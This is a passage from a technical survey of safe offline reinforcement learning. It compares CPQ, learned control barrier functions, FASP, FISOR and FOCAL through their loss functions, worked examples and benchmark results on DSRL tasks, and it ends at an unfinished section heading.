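| Task family | CPQ reward | CPQ cost | Imitation reward | Imitation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.02 | 10.58 | 0.35 | 6.05 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.32 | 5.28 | 0.72 | 10.58 |
| MetaDrive | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 3.21 |

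The split is even sharper on individual tasks. CPQ stays within the limit on 13 of the 26, but its highest reward on those is 0.08. Its reward is between −0.08 and −0.04 on all nine MetaDrive datasets, whatever the traffic density or the quality of the recorded driving. On the ball-running task, its reward is 0.85 and its cost is 13.67. On the ant running and circling tasks, both its reward and its cost are zero.

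The way CPQ sets α helps to explain both results. Xu and colleagues raise α only until the average estimated cost of the unrecorded actions reaches 1.5κ. Suppose κ is 10, so the average must reach 15, and two unrecorded actions have estimates of 28 and 4. Their average is 16, which meets the condition, yet the second action still passes the gate. The policy maximises reward among the actions that pass, so it will tend to choose that action if its estimated reward is high. Meanwhile, the estimate of 28 can raise the estimate for a safe recorded action nearby above 10, so that the gate excludes it.

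The gate also has no intermediate setting. An action with an estimated cost of 9.9 receives full reward, the same as an action with an estimated cost of zero. If every action in a state scores above 10, the policy's objective is zero for all of them and cannot rank them. The reward critic then passes that zero back to earlier states, so a few inflated estimates can remove the reward of a whole route. The third gap is that the penalty applies only in recorded states, so nothing in the loss raises the estimated costs once the policy reaches a state that is not in the log.

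Zheng and colleagues attribute CPQ's low returns to updating rewards only through approved actions. They also say that giving high costs to both unrecorded and unsafe actions distorts the critic and may make it generalise poorly. Their table contains only policy scores, so it can't be used to tell which mechanism has the larger effect on each task.

Two recent papers keep the penalty but try to limit the damage it does. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) compute each training target from several consecutive recorded steps instead of one. This moves the estimate towards the value of the recorded behaviour and reduces excess pessimism, but they test it on D4RL, a benchmark for reward without safety limits. In *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a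 sequence model to continue recorded trajectories and use the reward and cost critics only to bias what it generates. They report better results than strong baselines across DSRL's 38 tasks, and their policy adapts to a new cost limit without retraining. Their supporting analysis assumes nearly deterministic dynamics.

### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

CPQ builds its caution into the policy, so a developer who wants another policy has to train again. A control barrier function separates the two. It is a function B of the state, with B(x) ≤ 0 on the approved states, that any controller can be checked against. (Control engineers usually write it with the opposite sign.) The approved set must avoid the failure set, and in every approved state some action u must satisfy

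Ḃ(x,u) ≤ −k B(x)

where Ḃ is the rate at which B changes under that action and k is a positive constant. Deep inside the approved set, B is very negative and may rise quickly. At the edge, where B = 0, it may not rise at all. A system that always obeys the condition never leaves the approved set, so every state in that set is viable.

Suppose a drone can change its speed instantly and must stay at least one metre from a wall. With B = 1 − d, where d is the distance in metres, Ḃ equals the drone's speed u towards the wall, and the condition becomes u ≤ k(d − 1). For k = 0.5, the drone may approach at up to 2 metres per second from five metres away and up to 0.5 from two metres away. If its controller proposes 3 metres per second at five metres, the filter reduces this to 2, but it would leave a proposal of 1 unchanged.

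For several controls at once, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every time step:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −k B(x)

Here u_ref is the proposed action, and f and g describe the dynamics, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The action enters the dynamics linearly, so the constraint is linear and the problem is a quadratic program. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) reports that a computer can solve it about a thousand times a second.

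The margin h works as a barrier for this drone only because the drone can stop at once. It does not work for the braking car, because it is also negative at (1,2), where failure is already unavoidable, and no valid barrier can classify that state as safe. Castañeda and colleagues note that finding a function that satisfies the barrier condition everywhere is hard even with known dynamics. The quadratic program also needs f and g.

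### Conservative barriers, term by term

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, learn all of these from a log. One network models f and g, and another represents B. The log must label states as safe or unsafe. Five of the six losses make B behave like a barrier on the recorded data. In the sign used here they are as follows, with ε a small positive number that differs from loss to loss:

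| Loss | Applied to | Quantity to reduce | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | states labelled safe | max{0, ε + B(x)} | B clearly negative |
| Unsafe | states labelled unsafe | max{0, ε − B(x)} | B clearly positive |
| Ascent | records whose next state is safe | max{0, ε + Ḃ + kB} | the filter passes the recorded action |
| Descent | records whose next state is unsafe | max{0, ε − Ḃ − kB} | the filter blocks the recorded action |
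| Smoothness | all records | absolute value of B(x′) − B(x) | no jumps between neighbouring states |

(The names ascent and descent fit the original sign, in which safer states score higher.) Without a sixth loss, the result is a plain neural barrier, and nothing determines B in states that the log never visits. The sixth is the conservative penalty. For each safe state x, the program draws random actions v, uses the learned dynamics to predict the state x′_v that each leads to, and adds

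w × τ ln Σ_v exp( −B(x′_v) / τ )

to the loss. This is a soft maximum of −B, the safety score. It comes close to the score of whichever predicted state looks safest, and the closer the smaller τ is. Suppose three predicted states have B = −2, −1 and 1. With τ = 0.7, the value Tabbara and Sibai use in their navigation tasks, about 80 per cent of the upward push on B falls on the first state, 19 per cent on the second and 1 per cent on the third. So the penalty works mainly against the most optimistic guess, which is also the one that would do the most harm in a filter.

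CPQ penalises unrecorded actions, whereas the conservative barrier penalises the states those actions are predicted to reach. If the braking-car log doesn't include braking at (2,2), CPQ would inflate the cost of braking there. The conservative barrier's dynamics model predicts that braking leads to (1,1), where the safe loss keeps B negative, so the filter can allow braking, which would be a mistake on the oily road.

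Conservative Q-learning subtracts the value of the recorded action, and Tabbara and Sibai's penalty originally has the same form, the soft maximum minus the score of the recorded next state. Training can shrink this difference by lowering the scores of the random next states or by raising the score of the recorded one. Raising the recorded score would inflate it for reasons unrelated to safety, and the state that follows a safe state may itself be unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai therefore detach the recorded score, which means that the training program treats it as a constant when it updates the network. Only the other five losses then have much influence on the scores of recorded states.

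They also trained barriers without detaching. On a navigation task with camera images, two controllers that imitate the log collided in 36 and 22 per cent of episodes with no filter, and in 34 and 24 per cent with the undetached barrier, so the average stayed at 29 per cent. With detaching, neither collided. Detaching had a smaller effect on the other tasks. It reduced the average cost from 0.82 to 0.59 on a simulated swimmer and from 0.37 to 0.31 on a one-legged hopper, and on a simple navigation task there were no collisions with either version. One of the swimmer's five controllers did better without detaching, with a cost of 0.05 against 0.19 and more reward.

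The labels are a weaker point. On the swimmer and hopper tasks, Tabbara and Sibai label a state unsafe if the body exceeds a speed limit and safe otherwise. A state that has not failed but can no longer avoid failing is therefore labelled safe, and the ascent loss then trains the filter to pass the action that led there. In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) leave such states unlabelled at first. If a recorded run ends in a collision, they label only the collision as unsafe and leave the nine steps before it unlabelled, which cover 1.8 seconds in their simulations. During training, a helper network proposes the safest action it can find in each unlabelled state. They label the state safe only if that action leads to a state that the barrier classifies as safe and a separate detector finds similar to the data. Otherwise they label it unsafe.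 They report statistically safer and less cautious driving than earlier methods in tests that included physical robots.

### Labelling unlikely states unsafe

Castañeda and colleagues proposed a blunter remedy two years before the conservative barrier. Their log contains only safe demonstrations, and they require that none passes through a doomed state. With no unsafe examples, they generate some. They train a network to imitate the demonstrators, draw random actions in each recorded state, and keep those whose probability density under the imitator is below a threshold p. They use the learned dynamics to predict the state one step after each of these actions, and label that state unsafe. Predicting only one step keeps the generated examples close to the data, which helps the barrier network find a boundary. They then train the barrier with the safe, unsafe and ascent losses. In two simulated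 tasks with camera images, they found that the filter kept the system closer to the demonstrations and improved its safety.

The method fails when the log is dense. An action that one driver was unlikely to take may lead to a state that another driver reached safely, and that state is then labelled both safe and unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai found that the method was sensitive to p, and that a large value such as 0.1 often required retuning other settings to stop the network giving every state the same score.

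They also tried the most cautious labelling, marking every state reached by a random action unsafe, and it produced more violations than using no filter. The swimmer's five controllers averaged a cost of 1.49 without a filter and 6.92 with this one, or 6.63 with a larger network. The hopper's average rose from 0.74 to 1.02, and to 1.90 with the larger network. A barrier trained on contradictory labels has an unreliable gradient, and the quadratic program uses that gradient to decide which way to change the action. When no permitted action satisfies the constraint, Tabbara and Sibai's program takes the permitted action nearest the constraint boundary, so a barrier that rejects every action still determines which one is taken.

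### Four environments

Tabbara and Sibai compared the three barriers on the same four tasks. In the two navigation tasks, an agent crosses a plane to a goal and must avoid a round obstacle. It sees its position in the first task and only an overhead image in the second. The logs held 2,000 and 3,000 trajectories respectively, each with a mix of safe and unsafe runs. Success means reaching the goal, so an episode can count as both a success and a collision. The figures are percentages averaged over the two imitation controllers.

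| Filter | Position: success | Position: collisions | Image: success | Image: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 14.1 | 95 | 29 |
| Plain barrier | 94.5 | 0 | 73 | 11 |
| In-distribution barrier | 8.7 | 1.7 | 97 | 12 |
| Conservative barrier | 94.1 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

With positions as input, the conservative penalty adds nothing, probably because 2,000 trajectories cover a plane well. The agent rarely reaches the goal with the in-distribution barrier, which Tabbara and Sibai attribute to the overlapping labels. With images as input, the recorded trajectories lie further apart and the in-distribution barrier improves, while an agent using the plain barrier succeeds less often and still collides. The conservative barrier is clearly the best with images, although each pairing of controller and filter had only 50 episodes, and no collisions in 50 episodes is compatible with a true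 collision rate of up to about 6 per cent.

A third controller, which just heads for the goal, was harder to correct. In the image task, it collided in 80 per cent of episodes when the in-distribution barrier filtered its actions, 20 per cent with the plain barrier and 4 per cent with the conservative one. With the conservative barrier, it reached the goal only 58 per cent of the time. The actions to be filtered depend on the controller, and this one's were presumably less like the recorded actions from which the barriers were learned.

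The other two tasks, a swimmer and a hopper with speed limits, come from Safety-Gymnasium. On these tasks the barriers filter five controllers trained on the same logs, and the table gives the averages. FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues that learns a safety value only from recorded actions, uses its own policy.

| Filter | Swimmer: cost | Swimmer: reward | Hopper: cost | Hopper: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
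| None | 1.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Plain barrier | 2.34 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| In-distribution barrier | 5.10 | 0.39 | 2.23 | 0.35 |
| Conservative barrier | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| FISOR (own policy) | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The conservative barrier cuts the swimmer's cost by 60 per cent and its reward by 6 per cent. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, which is then divided by the limit of 20, so a cost of 0.59 means the swimmer still breaks its speed limit about 12 times per episode. Even with the filter, one of the five controllers stays over the cost limit in both tasks. With FISOR, the swimmer almost never breaks its speed limit, but it barely moves.

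The simplest baseline, a controller that imitates only the safe trajectories, has a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.57 on the hopper without a filter. Adding the conservative barrier changes these to 0.05 and 0.56. On the swimmer, the barrier reduces the cost from 0.12 to 0.03 at about the same reward. The filter's large gains on these two tasks therefore come from correcting other controllers, which a developer could have replaced with this one. On the image task, however, imitating safe trajectories still led to collisions in 22 per cent of episodes, and the filter removed them all.

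Two details of the set-up make the results harder to reproduce from a log alone. Tabbara and Sibai left out the descent loss, the smoothness loss or both in each environment, so none of the four tests used all six losses. For the swimmer and hopper, they also chose the best penalty weight and τ separately for each of three trained barriers, and the best point to stop training. If they judged this by running the system, a developer with only a log could not do the same. Researchers who later worked on offline barriers have also objected that the conservative penalty shrinks the approved set too far.

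### Pessimism about cost and reward together

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, return to penalised critics and address two of CPQ's weaknesses, its reliance on recorded states and its short view of danger. Their method, FASP, first scores each record by the largest discounted cost from that step onward in the log, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. Costs are 0 or 1, so a violation 13 steps ahead gives 0.95¹³, or 0.51, and one 14 steps ahead gives 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, FASP therefore labels a record unsafe if a violation occurs at that step or within the next 13. The label depends on what the recorded operator went on to do, so a state can be labelled unsafe even if a better action would have prevented the violation.

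FASP then trains a variational autoencoder that generates whole state-action pairs, whereas CPQ's only evaluates actions in recorded states. The autoencoder takes two extra inputs, the score and the cost still to come in the trajectory. A classifier trained on the labels identifies unsafe generated pairs. To generate unrecorded pairs, FASP sets the two extra inputs just outside their range in the log. It then passes each pair through the autoencoder again and counts it as unrecorded if the reconstruction is poor, for example worse than for 95 per cent of the training data.

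Training pushes the cost critic's average estimate for unsafe and unrecorded pairs above one threshold and the reward critic's average estimate for them below another. The reward penalty is for cases where the cost critic still misses a danger and a high reward would attract the policy to it. Tao and colleagues derive how low the reward threshold must be so that the reward collected on the way to a violation cannot outweigh the loss afterwards. Because both thresholds apply to averages, the critics can still miss a single bad pair, as in CPQ.

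On nine DSRL tasks, FASP averages a reward of 0.72 at a cost of 0.08, compared with 0.16 at 2.70 for CPQ and 0.48 at 0.25 for FISOR. However, these baseline results differ from those in Zheng and colleagues' table. On the car-circling task, CPQ gets a reward of 0.71 at a cost of 0.33 in the FASP results but 0.49 at 4.48 in Zheng and colleagues' table. Different cost limits could explain some of the gap in cost but hardly all of it, so FASP's margin over the baselines is less certain than the averages suggest.

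Tao and colleagues also varied the threshold that decides which records count as unsafe. A lower threshold makes the method look further ahead.

| Threshold | Car circling: reward | Car circling: cost | Point robot: reward | Point robot: cost | Ant velocity: reward | Ant velocity: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 2.40 | 0.97 | 4.50 | 1.21 | 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
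| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At 0.95 the method reacts only to a violation at the current step, and all three policies incur more than twice the cost limit. At 0.10 the ant no longer gets any reward. The best setting that stays within the limit is 0.75 for the car and 0.50 for the other two. Tao and colleagues found these settings by running each policy in the simulator.

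## The lowest risk among recorded actions: FISOR

FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning; Zheng et al., ICLR 2024) needs no penalty on unrecorded actions because its critic never evaluates them during training. The critic estimates the lowest risk among the recorded actions. FISOR then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions that the critic rates as safe, with more weight on those that earn more reward.

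### Two regressions

FISOR has two safety networks, Q(s,a) and V(s). For each recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, training moves Q(s,a) towards

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V(s′) }

In the exact recursion, V(s′) is the minimum of Q over all actions in s′. FISOR instead fits V to the Q values of the recorded actions, using a lopsided squared error:

- τ × (Q(s,a) − V(s))² when Q(s,a) is below V(s)
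- (1 − τ) × (Q(s,a) − V(s))² when Q(s,a) is above V(s)

If τ were 0.5, V(s) would settle at the average recorded risk. Zheng and colleagues use 0.9, so an estimate one unit above a recorded action's Q is penalized nine times as heavily as an estimate one unit below it. V(s) therefore settles nearer the lowest recorded risk. They adapted this loss from implicit Q-learning, which uses it the other way round to find the highest recorded reward, so the safety version is called reversed expectile regression.

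If the expectile is fitted exactly, V(s) is never below the lowest Q among the recorded actions, and it is higher whenever those actions differ in risk. The expectile can therefore cause false alarms but not unsafe approvals. Unsafe approvals come from network errors and the discount. On the Dubins car, where the true viable set is known, Wang and Zhang found that all of FISOR's errors were false alarms.

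### How common the safe action has to be

Suppose that a share p of the recorded actions in some state are safe, with Q = −1, and the rest are dangerous, with Q = +1. The average loss for a fitted value V is

pτ(V + 1)² + (1 − p)(1 − τ)(1 − V)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

V = [(1 − p)(1 − τ) − pτ] / [(1 − p)(1 − τ) + pτ]

The denominator is positive, so V ≤ 0 exactly when pτ ≥ (1 − p)(1 − τ), which simplifies to p ≥ 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9, the critic classifies the state as safe only if at least a tenth of the recorded actions are safe. If only one driver in twenty braked in time, V is 0.36 and the critic classifies the state as unsafe, even though the log contains a safe action from it.

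The required share grows when several such states follow one another. Suppose a fifth of the drivers in state B act safely and the others crash. Then V(B) = −0.38, and the critic classifies B as safe. One step earlier, in state A, a fifth of the drivers go on to B and the others crash. The safe action in A has a Q of −0.38 instead of −1 (ignoring the discount), and the fit gives V(A) = 0.04. The critic therefore classifies A as unsafe, although the log contains a safe action at both steps.

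In the experiments the numbers are less favourable still. DSRL records only a cost for each step, not a margin, so Zheng and colleagues set h = −1 where the cost is zero and h = 25 where it is positive. They chose 25 because FISOR worked best when the average predicted value was near zero, which a developer can check without running the system. If the dangerous actions have Q = 25, the condition for approval becomes

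p ≥ 25(1 − τ) / [25(1 − τ) + τ]

At τ = 0.9 this is about 74 per cent. Safe actions must now make up nearly three quarters of the records.

Discounting weakens this effect for distant violations. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads to a violation k steps later has Q = 26 × 0.99ᵏ − 1. For a violation 100 steps ahead, Q is 8.5 and the required share of safe actions falls to 49 per cent. For a violation 325 or more steps ahead, Q is below zero, so even a perfectly trained critic classifies the action as safe. If h were +1 at violations instead of 25, this would happen from 69 steps onwards. The value 25 therefore lets the critic detect more distant violations, but it also requires more safe examples near the danger. When the logged states are continuous, the relevant share is the share of safe actions across a neighbourhood of states, because the network gives similar states similar values.

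### Reward inside the approved set, least violation outside it

With the critic trained, FISOR gives the policy one of two goals, depending on the state. Where V(s) ≤ 0, the policy should earn as much reward as possible using actions with Q(s,a) ≤ 0. Where V(s) > 0, it should ignore reward and keep the worst violation as small as possible. In both cases it should stay close to the recorded behaviour. Zheng and colleagues prove that the best policy under these terms is the behaviour policy with each action's probability multiplied by a weight:

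- in approved states, exp(3 × A_r) if Q(s,a) ≤ 0, and zero otherwise
- in rejected states, exp(−5 × A_h)

Here A_r is the action's reward advantage, the amount by which its estimated total reward exceeds the state's value, and A_h = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the same difference for risk. FISOR learns the reward estimates by ordinary implicit Q-learning. In an approved state, a safe action with A_r = 0.5 gets a weight of 4.5, a safe action with A_r = −0.5 gets 0.22, and an unsafe action gets zero whatever its reward.

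FISOR caps the weights at 100 in approved states and 150 in rejected ones to stop a few records from dominating. In a rejected state, an action reaches the cap once its Q is about 1 below V(s). Since the values range from −1 to 25, an action that escapes the danger entirely can get the same weight as one that only slightly reduces it.

The policy is a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover a recorded action from a noisy copy of it. To choose an action, it starts from random noise and removes it in five steps. During training, FISOR multiplies the model's error on each record by that record's weight, and Zheng and colleagues prove that the trained model then samples from the weighted distribution. A simpler policy that outputs a single average action with some random spread would tend to steer toward an obstacle if half the recorded drivers had passed it on the left and half on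 the right.

At deployment, the policy draws 16 actions and executes the one with the lowest Q. This adds caution but loses some reward, because the policy chooses a slightly safer action over a more rewarding one even when both are well inside the approved range. Taking the minimum also favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. This does less harm than it would during the critic's training, because the 16 actions resemble recorded ones and the error in the chosen action's estimate does not spread to earlier states.

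FISOR can train its safety critic and reward critic without the policy because neither depends on it. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues adapted an earlier online method that also learns a worst-margin value but trains it together with the policy. Even with careful tuning and a term to keep the policy near the recorded actions, this method had a reward of −0.08 and a normalised cost of 17.13 on Bullet-Safety-Gym, while FISOR had 0.39 and 0.10. Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor results to the joint training and the policy's drift away from the data.

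### Results on 26 tasks

Zheng and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for all 26 DSRL tasks, with cost limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two families. The other methods in the table below all limit the total cost. CDT is a sequence model, TREBI plans trajectories with a diffusion model, COptiDICE adjusts how often the policy visits each state and action, and BCQ-Lag adds an adjustable cost penalty to a policy that stays near the data. Each pair of figures is the average reward and normalised cost.

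| Method | Tasks within limit | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 26 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| CDT | 8 | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 |
| TREBI | 5 | 0.28 / 1.36 | 0.56 / 2.45 | 0.13 / 3.18 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 0.29 / 5.94 | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.63 / 10.26 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0 | 0.38 / 11.38 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 |

CPQ stays within the limit on 13 tasks, mostly by doing very little. On 20 of the 26 tasks, FISOR has the highest reward of any method within the limit. On the other six, another method is also within the limit and has a higher reward. For example, CDT gets a reward of 0.58 on DroneRun at a lower cost than FISOR, which gets 0.30.

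FISOR's reward is sometimes close to zero, at −0.02 on CarButton1, 0.01 on CarButton2 and −0.04 on the swimmer task. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies low reward as FISOR's main drawback, though it finds FISOR safe under tight limits. False alarms could explain part of the low reward, because FISOR ignores reward in every state that the critic rejects.

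### What each part contributes

To check whether the worst-margin value matters, Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a value for total cost and left the rest of FISOR unchanged. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, reward fell on every task, from an average of 0.39 to −0.03, and average cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12. They attribute the lower reward to estimation errors, which a total-cost critic is sensitive to.

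The FISOR paper also plots the regions that each critic classified as safe in a small problem, where an agent with four state variables steers around two hazards. The true viable set is easy to compute by simulating the hardest braking and turning away. The safety value identified this set accurately, whereas the cost value rejected far too much of it. The data made the task easier for both critics, since half of the 100,000 transitions came from a trained controller and half from one with random settings.

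In the next experiment, every record from a rejected state had a weight of zero, so the policy learned nothing about how to behave there. Another experiment replaced the diffusion model with a Gaussian policy. The figures are normalised costs.

| Task | FISOR | No objective in rejected states | Gaussian policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 0.72 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 1.73 |
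| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 4.45 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 2.82 |

The rise in the middle column implies that the car often enters, or starts in, states that the critic rejects, because the policy's training in those states would hardly matter if the car always stayed in the approved set. Much of FISOR's safety on these tasks therefore comes from recovering in rejected states, which is a weaker property than never entering them.

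Zheng and colleagues varied τ and the number of sampled actions on CarPush1. A smaller τ and more samples made the policy more cautious, but neither had much effect on whether it stayed within the cost limit. In the small steering problem, a smaller τ also shrank the approved region, as expected from the condition p ≥ 1 − τ. They consider this acceptable because a smaller region is unlikely to include unsafe states.

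They also trained FISOR and the strongest competitors on half and on a tenth of the data. With a tenth, only FISOR still met the limits, although its costs rose a little. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* reports FISOR's results on four tasks with a quarter of the trajectories. On AntRun, the cost rose from 0.03 to 0.67, while the reward fell only from 0.45 to 0.40. On the other three, the cost stayed at or below 0.07. All four policies remained within the limit, but on AntRun the smaller dataset reduced safety more than reward.

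### How hard the constraint is

FISOR violates its safety constraint on 19 of the 26 tasks. Its average cost on the other seven is zero to two decimals. On CarPush2, the normalised cost is 0.89, which at a limit of 10 means a total cost of about 9 per episode. These results support a weaker claim than that of Zheng and colleagues, who describe FISOR as enforcing a hard constraint, meaning h(s) ≤ 0 at every step, and write that it is the only method that can "guarantee safety satisfaction in all tasks".

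According to the FISOR paper, the proof that the policy satisfies the constraint applies only if the log covers the states the policy will visit. Training can enforce Q(s,a) ≤ 0 in recorded states, but it can't control what the policy does outside them. The learned values are also only approximately optimal, even where data exists. Disturbances and probabilistic constraints could also be difficult for FISOR, according to the paper.

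Averages also hide differences between training runs. On CarGoal1, FISOR's cost is 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.57 across three runs. If all three had stayed below 1, the standard deviation would have been at most about 0.3, so at least one run exceeded the cost limit of 1.

Other researchers' figures for FISOR only partly agree with the original ones. Tabbara and Sibai's result for the swimmer matches. In November 2026, Wang and Zhang published a comparison on 17 tasks with a stated cost limit of 10. FISOR is within the limit on all but MetaDrive's easy-dense task, where its cost is 1.26 times the limit, or about 12.6 per episode. Zheng and colleagues reported 0.25 times a stricter limit of 5, or about 1.25 per episode. These totals can be compared because FISOR does not use the limit in training. The total cost on AntRun also differs, at 7.6 against the original 0.15. On MetaDrive's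 medium and hard roads, the differences are smaller and go in both directions.

If the stated limit applies to the whole comparison, FISOR would exceed the original limit of 5 on four of the 17 tasks (AntRun, DroneRun, and easy roads with medium and dense traffic). However, Wang and Zhang's table may mix results computed with different limits, because five of its CPQ results are identical to those of Zheng and colleagues, who used a limit of 5. Even with a limit of 5, FISOR's total cost on easy roads with dense traffic would be 6.3, five times the original result. Three training runs of 20 episodes each are evidently too few to determine whether FISOR stays within a limit on a given task.

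### The same critic with a different policy

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) lists FISOR as a hard-constraint baseline alongside LSPC-O, which replaces FISOR's diffusion model with a conditional variational autoencoder. FOCAL, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, also uses such an autoencoder and builds on LSPC's code. It keeps FISOR's safety critic, with the same values of h, γ and τ, and changes only the policy.

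FOCAL criticizes FISOR's exponential weights because they magnify errors in the critic. It proves that if the error in an advantage A is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the weight exp(A/T) has a standard deviation of √(exp(σ²/T²) − 1) times its mean. FISOR multiplies the advantage by 3 in approved states, so T = 1/3. The weight's standard deviation is then 31 per cent of its mean when σ = 0.1, and 290 per cent when σ = 0.5. Capping the weights limits this variation, but it gives all actions above the cap the same weight.

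Their alternative trains the policy to reconstruct each recorded action a as â, with a term that shifts â in a useful direction:

- in approved states, minimise ‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s,â), which moves â towards higher reward
- in rejected states, minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q(s,â), which moves â towards lower risk

Here Q_r is the reward critic, and λ_r and λ_h set the size of the shift. The policy can now go slightly beyond the recorded actions, and the update varies in proportion to the critic's error instead of exponentially. But training now relies on the critics at unrecorded actions. The loss does not penalise risk in approved states, so a reward gradient can move a barely safe action across the boundary. FOCAL proves a bound on how far the risk can rise. The bound grows with λ_r and covers only the training targets, not the actions the policy later takes.

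FOCAL also drops records in which the state's V is positive but the action's Q is not. Its developers call this a contradiction, since a state with a safe action should be safe. But with an expectile fit, it can happen without network error when safe actions are too rare among the records. The dropped records can then include the few recorded escapes from dangerous states, which FISOR would weight heavily. On the ant velocity task, the dropped records make up under 5 per cent of each training batch, and keeping them made little difference. The developers did not report the effect of keeping them on tasks with hazards to steer around.

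### Latent feasibility guidance

To choose an action, FOCAL draws 16 random codes and decodes each one into an action. The codes come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and their standard deviation depends on how safe the state looks:

standard deviation = −V(s), but at least 0.1 and at most 1

The codes vary widely far from danger, where V(s) is near −1, and so do the actions. The codes stay close to zero near the boundary and in all rejected states, so the decoder produces actions more typical of the recorded ones. FOCAL then executes the action with the highest estimated reward among those with Q ≤ 0. If there are none, it executes the action with the lowest Q, as FISOR always does.

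Only the adaptive spread stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks in the developers' comparison. On CarGoal1, its cost was 0.80, compared with 1.63, 1.36 and 1.43 for fixed spreads of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. A narrower spread isn't necessarily safer. On DroneRun, narrowing the fixed spread from 1 to 0.1 raised the cost from 0.80 to 1.33, while the adaptive spread had a cost of 0.58.

The table compares the two methods under the same limits as before. Two velocity tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, replace the CarPush tasks, so the Safety-Gymnasium averages differ from those above.

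| Task family | FISOR reward | FISOR cost | FOCAL reward | FOCAL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| MetaDrive | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

FISOR's scores on all 24 shared tasks are the same as those from 2024, so they are not independent evidence. FOCAL earns more reward than FISOR on 16 of the 26 tasks and less on nine. The largest gain is on Hopper, where reward rises from 0.14 to 0.83 with no recorded cost. On MetaDrive, FOCAL's cost is nearly three times FISOR's and its reward is no higher.

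FOCAL's average cost is within the limit on every task, but not every run is. On CarGoal2, the mean cost over three runs is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 1.10. Costs cannot be negative, so one run must have had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit.

FOCAL is also faster than FISOR. On Walker2d, it takes 1.43 seconds to run 1,000 steps, including the simulation, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR, whose diffusion model needs several passes per action. A robot that must act every 10 milliseconds could use FOCAL but not FISOR on the same hardware.

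### How often the critic is wrong in use

The FOCAL paper also checks the critic's verdicts on the actions the policy executed. It counts a step as unsafe if a violation occurred at that step or later in the episode. An unsafe approval is an unsafe step at which the critic approved the action, and a false alarm is a safe step at which it rejected the action.

| Task | Unsafe approvals, share of unsafe steps | False alarms, share of safe steps |
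|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Swimmer velocity | no unsafe steps | 20.3% |
| Ant velocity | no unsafe steps | 9.2% |

FOCAL executes a rejected action only when all 16 candidates fail the check. On DroneRun, this happened at nearly a third of the steps that turned out safe, and the policy gave up reward to take the least risky candidate. The critic approved the action at a quarter of the steps that led to a violation.

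The labels depend on what the policy did afterwards. An approved action may have been safe, with a later mistake causing the violation, and a violation hundreds of steps away counts as much as one at the next step. The figures therefore overstate how often the critic approves unsafe actions, by an unknown amount. They are still the most direct evidence of how this kind of critic performs in larger problems, where nobody can compute the true viable set.

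The mix of safe and unsafe trajectories in the dataset also matters. In the three velocity datasets examined for FOCAL, under 3 per cent of trajectories have no violations, which is too few to train on alone. Training used the lowest-cost fifth of trajectories instead. The resulting policies all had zero cost, but the ant's reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 and the hopper's from 0.83 to 0.27, while the half-cheetah's stayed about the same. The retained trajectories still had average costs of 10 to 19, so this experiment doesn't show how the critic would behave on data from careful operators, with almost no violations.

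## Growing the horizon one step at a time: monotone viability learning

An exactly fitted expectile can only make FISOR's critic too cautious. But the discount, which FISOR shares with most methods that learn a worst margin, makes a critic classify states as safe when failure from them is certain but far off.

### How the discount moves the boundary

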